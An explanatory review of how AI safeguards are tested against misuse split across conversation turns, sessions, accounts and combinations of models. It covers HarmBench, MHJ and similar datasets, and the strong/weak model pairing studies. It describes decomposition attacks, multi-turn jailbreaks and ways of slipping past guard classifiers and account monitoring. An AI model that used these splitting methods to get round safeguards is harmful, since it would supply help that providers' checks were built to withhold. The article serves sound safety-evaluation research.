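# Benchmarks and Red-Team Evaluations for Misuse Split Across Turns, Sessions and Models

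## Why safeguards are tested against split-up tasks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help with harmful work as well as useful work. The companies that offer them try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who abuse the service. Developers and outside researchers test these safeguards by playing the attacker, which they call red teaming. They also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules, to compare models.

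Most safeguard tests give the model one openly harmful request at a time. A careful attacker can instead break the task into pieces that each look benign, get help with the pieces, and assemble the answers. Researchers call this a decomposition attack, and several groups have built tests for it since 2024.

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot and forbids it to write their essays. A pupil asks for an essay on the causes of the First World War, and the chatbot refuses. She then asks for a list of causes, then an outline, then a sample paragraph on the alliances, then a smoother version of a paragraph she pastes in. A diligent pupil might ask for any of these, but with enough such requests she gets the essay the chatbot refused to write.

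### The layers of protection

OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026) lists safeguards for the GPT-6 Astra model: refusals by the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and the detection and disruption of abuse after the event. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes much the same arrangement. Each layer's ability to catch a split-up task depends on how much of the user's activity it receives.

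In refusal training, developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline until it declines similar ones. When the model answers, it normally has only the current session to go on, meaning one conversation and its history. When the pupil asks for a conclusion, the model therefore has evidence that she has already collected an introduction and four paragraphs if she did so in the same chat, but not if she did so yesterday in another one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes one exception, a feature that combines safety signals from several conversations, which the company tested on cases of self-harm and violence.

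Guard models are classifiers, separate from the main model, that label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. For Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over the messages in every conversation to detect biological, chemical and cybersecurity content. A slower model then decides whether to block the response.

A filter can miss harmful content when it sees only part of an exchange. Anthropic's first filters judged prompts and answers separately. Testers got past them by breaking harmful text into harmless-looking segments for the model to reassemble, or by having the model disguise its answer. These are jailbreaks, inputs or conversations that make a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a filter that reads each answer together with its prompt cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers.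 The new filter needed 50% more computing, which Anthropic then reduced by first screening all traffic with a method that uses less.

Filters also flag harmless use by mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of benign users, sessions or requests that a monitor flags. Anthropic's first classifiers raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic.

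Account monitoring covers the most context. When monitoring for harmful cyber work and monitoring Claude's computer use, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks like a violation "only in aggregate". The company can then warn the user or close the account, though usually after the model has answered. OpenAI has also widened the context of its cyber monitoring, but only for users it already regards as high risk, and it may never identify an attacker as high risk if each of their messages looks ordinary.

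### The single-request test

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out to standardise the usual test after finding at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers. Their benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours, from cybercrime to harassment, 400 of them in text and 110 involving images. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, and the target model answers each prompt once. A grader then marks the answer 1 if the model exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to, and 0 if it did not. For everything except copyright the grader is itself a language model, which the team fine-tuned for the job. The attack success rate is the average of the marks:

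ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the prompts, f is the target model and c is the grader. If 30 prompts out of 200 work, the rate is 15%. Other tests count tasks instead of prompts, so the term is best understood as the share of harmful tasks in a test set that the attacker completes, by that test's own criterion. Small details can change the rate, such as how long an answer researchers allow. Under older grading methods, this length could change the rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench uses a fixed length.

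HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack worked against every model, but each model was vulnerable to at least one. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standard test of whether a model refuses robustly.

One HarmBench attack method needs twenty minutes of computing to write a single prompt, but all the attacks try to get the whole harmful output in one answer. Two decisions that make sense for a test of refusal exclude split-up tasks. The team removed dual-intent requests, which a student and a criminal might both send, because developers would be unlikely to want a model to refuse them. However, a decomposition attack consists of such requests. The experiments also focused on the model's own refusals and left out filters and account monitoring. Applied to the school's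 chatbot, HarmBench would request the full essay in many clever ways and count how often the chatbot wrote it, but would never request only an outline.

### Splitting over turns, sessions and models

The pupil's simplest option is to spread her requests over the turns of one conversation. This hides the essay from any filter that judges each message or exchange alone. The model, or a filter that reads the whole conversation, can still recognise the pattern, but may do so only after most of the essay has been written. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that human testers with several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which automated single-turn attacks had reported single-digit success rates. Some of that gap is surely due to using human attackers, and Li, Han and colleagues urge caution about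 the comparison.

She can also open a new chat for every question. The model then has no access to her earlier questions, and neither does a filter that checks one conversation at a time. Only monitoring her account can connect the questions. If she borrows her classmates' logins, that fails too, because the school's records show several pupils who each asked one innocent question. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume the defender can track a user by a stable identifier, but acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts to avoid this. OpenAI's threat model for Astra also includes permissible steps that a user combines "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools".

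Requests are sometimes hard to link even without such tricks. OpenAI reports this problem with a different monitor, which checks Astra's own conduct for unauthorised actions. Some requests from software developers carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor cannot connect them into a sequence.

The hardest case for a provider is a task spread over different models. The pupil asks the school's chatbot for facts and arguments, then has a second chatbot, one with no rule about essays, write them up. The school's chatbot never receives a request for an essay. Brown and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a strong model with safeguards and a weak model that is less capable but complies with harmful requests and can run on his own computer. He breaks up the task, sends the parts that look benign to the strong model, and has the weak one put the answers together. Even perfect records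 of his account with the strong model's provider would contain only those parts. Because the weak model could have done some of the work alone, researchers also measure misuse uplift, which is the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus his rate with the weak model alone.

An attacker can combine all of these methods. Flagging everyone whose questions might add up to a prohibited task can catch far more honest users than attackers. Suppose 10,000 pupils use the chatbot and ten of them are assembling essays from its answers. Honest pupils also ask for outlines, so a monitor might flag some of them by mistake. If it flags 1% of them, it will wrongly accuse about 100 pupils and catch at most ten cheats.

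### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people. According to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025), police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A sport shooter or a holidaymaker could ask any of these questions. Brown and colleagues open their paper with this case because a test built from openly harmful requests would not cover it.

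Police also said that Livelsberger had tried to work out how much explosive he needed and what would set it off, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, which answered 21 and refused one. The newspaper also reported that Livelsberger made his queries on 27 December, the day before he rented the vehicle. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he spread his questions out to avoid detection, so the case is weak evidence about deliberate splitting. It does show a chatbot answering a series of questions that look alarming in hindsight.

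The Livelsberger case is even weaker evidence of how much the model helped. OpenAI told ABC News that ChatGPT had supplied information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University told the Review-Journal he thought Livelsberger could have found all of it elsewhere, while Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the paper she thought a model should plainly refuse to give some of those answers. When police described the queries, investigators had not yet ruled out several possible sources of ignition, so it was unclear whether any answer had contributed to the explosion. The sheriff doubted that the queries could have been flagged beforehand.

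A second example in Brown and colleagues is less dramatic but fits the pattern better. They cite a 2025 threat report by Nimmo and colleagues on people who sought remote jobs under false identities. These people used language models for help with things like cover letters and interview answers, which millions of honest applicants also want. The provider had to examine many sequences of requests together to detect the scheme.

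### What every test has to decide

A test built from such cases must first set an attacker budget, meaning the queries, time, money, accounts, skill and other models that the attacker may use. HarmBench grades one answer per prompt. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, the attacker adapts over several turns and may make n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A larger n makes the test much harder to pass. If an attack worked 1% of the time and each attempt were independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and because a model may resist a whole family of attacks for the same reason. OpenAI runs this test on the model without its production safeguards, so the result doesn't measure the effect of bans or account monitoring.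 For split-up tasks, the number of accounts may matter as much as the number of queries, because an attacker with many accounts can divide the task among them.

The test tasks should be ones the strong model refuses when they are undivided, since otherwise an attacker has no need to split them. They should also be too hard for a weak model to do alone, or the strong model's safeguards hardly matter. HarmBench does badly on this second requirement. When Brown and colleagues tried its chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks with a simple jailbreak, most of the models they tested scored above 80%, and the weak ones also did well. A test of monitors also needs benign controls, which are harmless examples that match the harmful ones, to measure false positives.

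The success criterion is the easiest of these choices to overlook. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success, even if the resulting program would not run, in order to separate a model's willingness from its skill. That standard is too generous for a split-up task, because the pieces have to be correct and fit together. A covert adversary also aims to avoid refusal and detection, which a test that grades only the finished product would miss. Such a test would record a success even if the provider had closed the adversary's account halfway through, provided the adversary had saved enough pieces by then.

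## Human testers over many turns: the MHJ dataset

In August 2024 the data company Scale AI released Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a set of 537 conversations in which professional testers got a language model to give harmful help. The conversations contain 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each.

Li and colleagues built the dataset because several new defences looked almost unbreakable when tested with single-turn automated attacks. Ordinary users talk to a chatbot over many turns, so the team commissioned people to attack the defences that way.

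### How the testers worked

The testers used a chat window much like ChatGPT's. They had no access to the model's internal workings, and they could not edit its earlier replies or write the opening words of its next one. They could change the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

The team took 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, excluding those about copyright. For each behaviour, one tester had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. If the answer covered only part of the behaviour, a second tester made a new attempt without seeing the first. A reviewer checked every full success against HarmBench's grading instructions. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester made a new attempt, which another reviewer checked. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the approved conversations, and the team discarded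 any that it rated harmless.

GPT-4o accepted 88% to 94% of the conversations that the reviewers had approved. Li and colleagues call the resulting success rates a conservative lower bound, which seems fair, since a conversation counted only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all approved it. The automated attacks had to pass a slightly easier check, in which GPT-4o graded the answers first and one person then reviewed those it flagged.

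Most of the testers had already probed at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six testers attacked each defence.

### Results on four defences

All four defences were modified versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Two of them, RR and CYGNET, alter the model's internal activations to make harmful output less likely. LAT trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances to those activations, and DERTA trains it to stop and refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Li and colleagues added no guard models or other filters, so they mostly tested the model's own resistance, and their results are little evidence of how a service with several layers of protection would perform.

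For comparison, they ran six automated attacks on the three defences with public code. Two used the model's internals, which the human testers could not use. They also calculated a combined rate, which counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six broke it.

| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack | Mean time of a human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
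| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | not run | not run | 16.5 minutes |

Human testers beat the combined attacks by 19.6 percentage points on DERTA, 43.4 on RR and 65.4 on LAT. Gray Swan AI's paper on CYGNET, its closed system, reports 0% for the comparable automated attacks. Li and colleagues warn against comparing that figure with their 70.4% for human testers, because they may have given the model different instructions. They also left out 17 successes that came only after CYGNET had detected harmful content. The public chat page would have ended the conversation at that point, but the programming interface let testers continue. Counting them would raise the rate to 77.5%.

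Automated scores predicted poorly how the defences would compare against human testers. RR and LAT performed about equally well against the six automated attacks, but the human success rate was almost 24 percentage points higher against LAT. Some of that difference may come from the testers, because different people worked on different defences and their skill varied.

The mean times exclude failed attempts, and no tester could take longer than 30 minutes, so the means understate how long a typical behaviour would take to break. But the testers had 240 varied behaviours to get through, while a real attacker usually cares about one or two and can spend days on them.

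The experiment had no benign controls, so it gives no false-positive rate. The testers' survey comments suggest that this omission matters. Several complained that the models refused harmless questions, and one, who called the defences "all TOO safe", said they would look for another product.

### The unlearning test

Li and colleagues also tested machine unlearning, in which developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model instead of training it to withhold that knowledge. They applied a method called RMU to the same Llama model. They then took 43 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and rewrote them as open-ended questions.

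The testers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to make progress in 30 minutes. The team therefore removed the time limit, let the testers choose which questions to attempt, and stopped after 240 hours in total, or about five and a half hours per question. The human success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than the human rate on any of the four HarmBench defences.

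That doesn't show that unlearning protects better than refusal training. The questions were more technical, the testers worked under different rules, and the team graded the answers by hand because HarmBench's grading instructions do not cover this kind of knowledge. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of rates. They suspect that an attacker would need subject expertise to do well. This is plausible, since someone who can't recognise a correct answer will find it hard to steer a conversation towards one.

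### How much of the gap is due to turns?

Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.62% took more than one turn. This figure does not by itself show that the extra turns beat the defences. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, describes MHJ as demonstrating that skilled humans exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that single-turn automation does not reproduce.

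The experiment can't support such a specific conclusion because the humans had several advantages at once. They were experienced, each had half an hour and no message limit, and up to three of them could work on one behaviour. Some mention in the survey that they started over or went back to an earlier point in the conversation after a bad reply, so one 30-minute slot could contain many attempts. The 91.62% figure doesn't establish that conclusion either, because the testers had no reason to finish in one turn. A conversation counts as multi-turn even if the opening message failed and the third would have worked alone.

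The study has no comparison group of equally skilled testers who get the same half hour but must start a new conversation for every message. Li and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for future work, along with condensing multi-turn attacks into one turn.

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) condensed each MHJ conversation into a single prompt in three ways and ran both the originals and the condensed versions on four models. On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the single prompts 68.2% to 85.8%. On Llama-3-70B, the single prompts did slightly worse, at 59.2% to 63.1% against 67.0%. The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5 points overstates the advantage of single prompts, because it takes the best of the three prompts for each conversation and so gives the single-turn side three tries against one. The single prompts also produced fewer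 of the most harmful answers on some models. On GPT-4o-mini, 31.7% of the original conversations got the maximum harmfulness score, against 22.9% for the best of the three condensed versions.

Still, these conversations evidently kept most of their effectiveness when the back-and-forth was removed. In other tests, the effect of using multiple turns has varied by model. Gibbs and colleagues, in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same attacks and found clear differences in both directions, though they ran each prompt only once.

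Turns also let an attacker learn from the model's replies. Condensing a finished conversation can't measure the value of that, because the testers had already done their learning before Ha and colleagues condensed it. *AutoAdv* (2025) comes closer, with an automated attacker that revises its approach after each reply. It succeeded 86% of the time within five turns and 35% of the time with one. However, five turns are also five chances, and at least one of five independent tries at 35% each would succeed about 88% of the time. Real tries are not independent, so feedback probably did help, but the two figures aren't enough to determine how much. *AMT-X* (2026) credits several later automated multi-turn attackers with closing the gap that MHJ exposed, which suggests that the gap did not depend on human skill.

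Many MHJ conversations don't split up a task at all. Li and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into seven categories by main tactic. Only one category consists of turns that seem harmless individually but eventually add up to a harmful request. This tactic worked against all four defences, but so did disguising a harmful request, and so did asking directly. MHJ is therefore good evidence that persistent people could beat these defences in conversation, but much weaker evidence about decomposition attacks.

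### Replayed and live conversations

Researchers who want to use MHJ on a newer model usually replay it, meaning that they send the old messages again. In a live test, by contrast, the attacker writes each message after reading the model's latest reply. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, describe a conversation with a formula that makes the difference easy to state:

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

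Here M is the model, qₜ is the attacker's message at turn t, rₜ is the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before that turn. An adaptive attacker in a live test chooses qₜ based on Hₜ₋₁, while a replay takes qₜ from a script regardless of the model's earlier replies.

A tester might replay a pupil's successful conversation with last year's school chatbot on a new chatbot. The pupil had asked for an essay outline, then a paragraph on the outline's second point, then a smoother version of that paragraph. If the new chatbot refuses to give an outline, the replay still sends the pupil's next message, asking for a paragraph on the outline's second point, whereas a real pupil would have rephrased the first request.

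A low success rate on replayed conversations is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform against an attacker who adapts. Developers may also have trained their models on the published conversations. They have had two years to do so, since the dataset was last updated on 19 September 2024, according to its download page, Scale AI's *MHJ* (2024). A high success rate is more informative, because an adaptive attacker could start with the same messages and improve on them.

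The selection of conversations limits MHJ too. It contains only successful attacks, so a researcher cannot use it to learn which approaches usually fail or to estimate how often an attack works. The published human success rates imply about 685 successes on HarmBench, well above the 537 conversations in the dataset. Scale AI removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for legal and safety reasons, so a replay of the public dataset underrepresents the subjects where misuse could do the most damage. The company also removed all the models' replies.

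### Later conversation benchmarks

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is larger and broader than MHJ, with 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese, each three to ten turns long. The dialogues cover six areas, including privacy, fairness and legality, and use seven kinds of attack. Human annotators wrote the user turns in live conversations with one of three chatbots, and experts reviewed each dialogue twice. Annotators could also stop when the chatbot had firmly refused, so unlike MHJ, the dataset isn't limited to successful attacks.

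The test replays the recorded dialogue more rigidly than with MHJ. Cao and colleagues give the model under test this dialogue as its history, including the original chatbot's replies, so both qₜ and Hₜ₋₁ in the formula are fixed. This makes models easy to compare, since each one faces an identical situation. But it also attributes replies to the model that it didn't write, which the MHJ testers could not do. If the original chatbot had already gone along with a harmful request, the new model has to respond as though it had done so itself.

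Other language models grade each reply from 1 to 10 on whether it recognises the danger, handles it safely and keeps to a consistent position. The dialogue's score is that of its worst turn, and a score below 7 counts as a successful attack. Of the 19 models, Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.6%, and GPT-4o had the lowest. The newest models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025. Among the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, DeepSeek-R1 did best and o3-mini did worst. Under one kind of attack, safety scores fell noticeably after the fourth turn.

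In the main results, every model's average score in every area lies between 6.6 and 8.4, so moving the success threshold of 7 by one point could change the success rates a great deal. A reply that scores 6 may also be merely careless, while MHJ required an answer that fully carried out the harmful behaviour.

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to write the attacks. They collected harmful requests from earlier datasets, including MHJ, and trained models to turn them into conversations of two to six turns. They kept the conversations that worked against several models, rewrote borderline ones, and repeated the process until they had 10,389 conversations. This selection partly builds a high success rate into the dataset. The conversations are scripts, so testing a model with them is again a replay.

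Song and colleagues also ran the older datasets on models from 2025, which gives a rough idea of how MHJ has aged. They graded every answer with both Meta's guard model Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the success rates for one try per conversation, with Llama Guard's figure first.

| Conversations | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | 40% / 70% | 40% / 68% | 44% / 17% |
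| SafeDialBench (English) | 8% / 64% | 14% / 63% | 15% / 43% |
| MultiBreak | 75% / 80% | 68% / 70% | 81% / 48% |

The old MHJ conversations still worked fairly often on these models, but the graders disagree so much that a precise figure would be misleading. On GPT-4.1-mini, MultiBreak's lead over MHJ is about 35 points according to Llama Guard and 10 according to GPT-4o-mini. People who checked a sample of that model's MultiBreak answers agreed with the GPT grader 91% of the time and with Llama Guard 79% of the time, which supports the smaller figure. Neither grader was reliable on Qwen3-8B. The GPT grader agreed with people only 14% of the time, and Llama Guard flagged more than half of the answers that people considered harmless.

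All three models are small or inexpensive, and neither SafeDialBench nor MultiBreak includes a model released in 2026. Their results can't be carried over to a system such as GPT-6 Astra, which also runs classifiers alongside the model.

MT-JailBench runs new attacks on the target model instead of replaying old conversations. Zhang and colleagues tested five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours, giving each the same budget of turns, retries, messages to the model and overall strategies. Two of the attacks write every message in response to the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages in advance but can revise them after a failure, so they too are more adaptive than a replay. With equal budgets, the ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and some lost much of their advantage. Changing the grader also changed the results. Some of the advantage that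 earlier papers had attributed to better attacks came from bigger budgets, and the comparison between MHJ's human testers and automated attacks has the same problem.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety evaluations, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in their behaviours, turn limits, graders and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the safeguard, whether each trial starts afresh, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. For split-up tasks, the definition of success matters most. In MHJ, GPT-4o graded each reply in a conversation and accepted the conversation if it found any of them harmful. MultiBreak and MT-JailBench also look for harmful replies. A pupil who collected an outline and five separate paragraphs and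 joined them herself would probably count as a failure in all three.

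## Several models used together: tests of model combinations

A pupil who joins the pieces herself needs some writing skill. If she lacks it, a second chatbot can join them, and a test then has to grade the two chatbots' combined output. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers graded only the final output, so an attack could succeed even if every reply from the strong model was harmless.

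The attack works because many harmful tasks combine hard but benign parts, which the strong model will do, with easy but harmful parts, which a compliant weak model can do. The adversary doesn't need a jailbreak because they never ask the strong model for anything it would refuse.

### How the adversary divides the work

Jones and colleagues give the adversary a set of models M and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is what he wants and 0 if it is not. At turn n he looks at τ, the record of all earlier prompts and outputs, and chooses the next prompt and the model to send it to:

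a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The adversary wins if an output passes the test within N turns and loses otherwise. If M contains only one model, this is the usual single-model evaluation.

The adversary must also be unable to do the task himself, since otherwise he could write the harmful text and have any model copy it. This is true when the models are more capable than he is, or when he wants the attack to run automatically. Jones and colleagues mostly study automatic attacks. A person fixes the strategy in advance, and the models carry it out on hundreds of tasks. Because nobody adapts the strategy to particular failures, Jones and colleagues regard their success rates as a lower bound.

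In half of the experiments, a person decides how to split each kind of task. The strong model makes a harmless version of the product, and the weak model then alters it. In the school example, the pupil might have the school's chatbot write an encyclopedia entry on the causes of the war, which the rules allow, and then have the second chatbot turn it into an essay.

When a harmful task has no obvious division, the weak model proposes three harmless tasks that resemble it. The strong model solves these, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples. The pupil's second chatbot might ask for entries on three other wars and imitate them in its own essay.

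### Results on four kinds of task

The strong models were OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with Opus the most capable of the three Claude models. The weak models were six open models, which anyone can download and run. A person split two of the tasks into parts, writing code with a deliberate security flaw and making explicit images. The weak model split two more, writing hacking scripts and writing tweets to turn particular readers against a politician.

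To check that the combination mattered, the team also gave each model the whole task, then had each model do all the parts itself. The table shows how often, across 300 tasks, the resulting code both worked and contained the flaw.

| Weak model | Alone, undivided task | Alone, doing all parts | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
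| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

The main result is that Llama 2 70B and Opus together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded 3% on the undivided task. Opus never succeeded alone because it refused every time. Llama failed mostly because it lacked skill. It refused 46% of the undivided tasks but only 3% when the task was split and it did every part itself. Even then, it produced code that worked but was flawed only 3.3% of the time. Splitting the task therefore helped little unless Opus wrote the original program.

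Mistral 7B with Opus had the highest success rate, but Mistral's rate was already 24.3% alone. Mixtral's rate rose only six points with Opus and did not rise with Haiku. The paper's title refers to combinations of safe models, which describes the Llama pair much better than the Mistral and Mixtral pairs.

The other tasks gave similar results. For images of people in unrealistic settings, neither image model exceeded 2% alone, but together they reached 30%. On hacking scripts, Mixtral rose from 10.8% to 21.5% with help from Opus. For the tweets, the advantage of combining models was 5% with one target reader and 33% when the same tweets had to influence two readers. However, GPT-4 simulated these readers from old posts by accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so this is very weak evidence about influencing real people.

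GPT-4 also graded the code and the scripts. Jones and colleagues chose it because experts would have cost too much for 12,000 outputs, and they admit that some of the team struggled to judge the code without a model's help. They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too big for grading errors to explain, which is convincing for Llama 2 70B but less so for a gain of six points. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions, so they may suit Claude's abilities better than a real attacker's projects would.

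### Stronger models, larger gains

Jones and colleagues report that success rises with the capability of both models, and they expect this kind of misuse to get worse. Their data support this only loosely. Averaged over the five weak models in the table, pairs with Opus succeeded 27.5% of the time, and pairs with Haiku or Sonnet succeeded 23.7% of the time. Pairs with Sonnet did no better than pairs with Haiku, although Sonnet was the more capable model.

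The trend for weak models is larger but uneven. Llama 2 70B did far better than the smaller Llama 2 models, but the 13B version did worse than the 7B version, and Mistral 7B beat the larger Mixtral in every pair. Refusals explain some of this. Llama 2 13B refused about 84% of the time even when it only had to edit finished code, so its poor results had little to do with skill. An attacker would choose another model or train this one further to remove its refusals.

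The team queried the Claude models and DALL-E 3 in April and May 2024. Developers have since released several generations of better models, both open and closed, so the percentages are poor estimates for any current pair. But the test's arrangement of a strong and a weak model is still in use, and Brown and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark around it.

### Why a verdict on one model is not enough

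In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a harmful task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself. They chose this definition because it matches how developers test. Opus was safe by this standard, since a developer testing it alone would have recorded a 0% success rate on the flawed-code task, but it still raised Llama's success rate by about 40 points.

Jones and colleagues prefer to treat safety as a property of the whole collection of available models, rather than call a model safe if it always refuses to produce harmful output. The refusal standard would make a spell-checker unsafe, since it will correct a threatening letter. It would also make a powerful new model that always refuses safe, even if it gave users of today's open models abilities they previously lacked.

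A model's contribution to misuse can grow after its release, even if the model itself stays the same, because someone else may release a better model to combine it with. Jones and colleagues therefore want red teaming to continue for as long as a model is in use. Even their small experiment had 15 pairs of language models. Testing every pair on the market is impossible, so a developer would have to pick the few weak models that a sensible attacker would pick.

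Because the strong model's provider can't inspect what the weak model does, Jones and colleagues suggest that websites where people share code could screen uploads for planted flaws. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, require many organisations to cooperate, and miss any script the attacker runs himself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket statement because some safety measures make sense at the model level.

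The flawed-code experiment gives the reply some support. Llama 2 13B's refusals stopped most attempts, and Opus's refusals forced the adversary to leave the last step to a less capable model, which then failed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues did not test a version of Opus without refusals, so nobody can tell from their data how much protection the refusals gave. Refusal training may have helped a lot here, though it was far from sufficient.

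### Measuring what the attacker learns

Code either works or doesn't, but an attacker may want knowledge, which he can gain by degrees. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose to score an attack by how far the model's answers move the attacker towards the correct answer to a forbidden question. They call this quantity impermissible information leakage:

IIL = p(a\*|h, q) × log [ p(a\*|h, q) / p(a\*|q) ]

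Here q is the forbidden question, a\* is its correct answer, and h is the information the attacker has collected. The attacker answers correctly with probability p(a\*|q) before collecting h and p(a\*|h, q) afterwards.

Suppose a quiz forbids pupils to ask a chatbot which of four composers was born first. A pupil who has no idea gives each composer a 25% chance. She asks the chatbot about each composer's life separately, and then gives the correct one an 80% chance. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.25), or about 0.93. If misleading answers had lowered that chance to 10%, the leakage would be about −0.09.

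The first factor keeps tiny changes from getting high scores. A rise from 1% to 3.2% multiplies the pupil's belief by the same amount as a rise from 25% to 80%, but at 3.2% she would still almost certainly get the question wrong. The leakage for the smaller rise is only 0.04.

HarmBench tests whether a model's output belongs to a forbidden set. No such set defines leakage, and every reply in the composer example is harmless. Leakage also depends on the attacker, since someone who already assigns 97% probability to the correct answer has almost nothing left to learn.

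To test the idea, Glukhov and colleagues had a small model attack a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, whose inputs and outputs were filtered by guard models. The questions came from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues also used, and all of them would have set off the filter if asked directly. The small model could send six messages. It broke each question into simpler ones, extracted useful information from the replies, and answered the original question again. For comparison, the team adapted PAIR, an automated method in which a model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak prompt.

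| Attack | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Splitting | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Splitting leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, although its advantage in chemistry with Mistral could easily be chance. Splitting also set off the filters less often. With Llama as the attacker, the biology attacks caused about one flag per 33 attacks, so a provider that closed accounts after a single flag would catch few of them. Llama 3.1 8B has refusal training, which suggests that the attacker's model doesn't need to be especially compliant.

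These results come from 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions. For the 2025 version, Glukhov and colleagues used 744 questions, including some on cybersecurity, and attacked four larger models. Splitting questions again leaked more information than PAIR did. It also worked about as well against a model with DERTA training, one of the defences in the MHJ study, and against a model that had undergone unlearning. Unlearning had cut that model's own WMDP score from 66% to 37.5%. Presumably the model had kept enough general knowledge to answer the simpler questions, though the team lacked the computing power to tune the unlearning properly.

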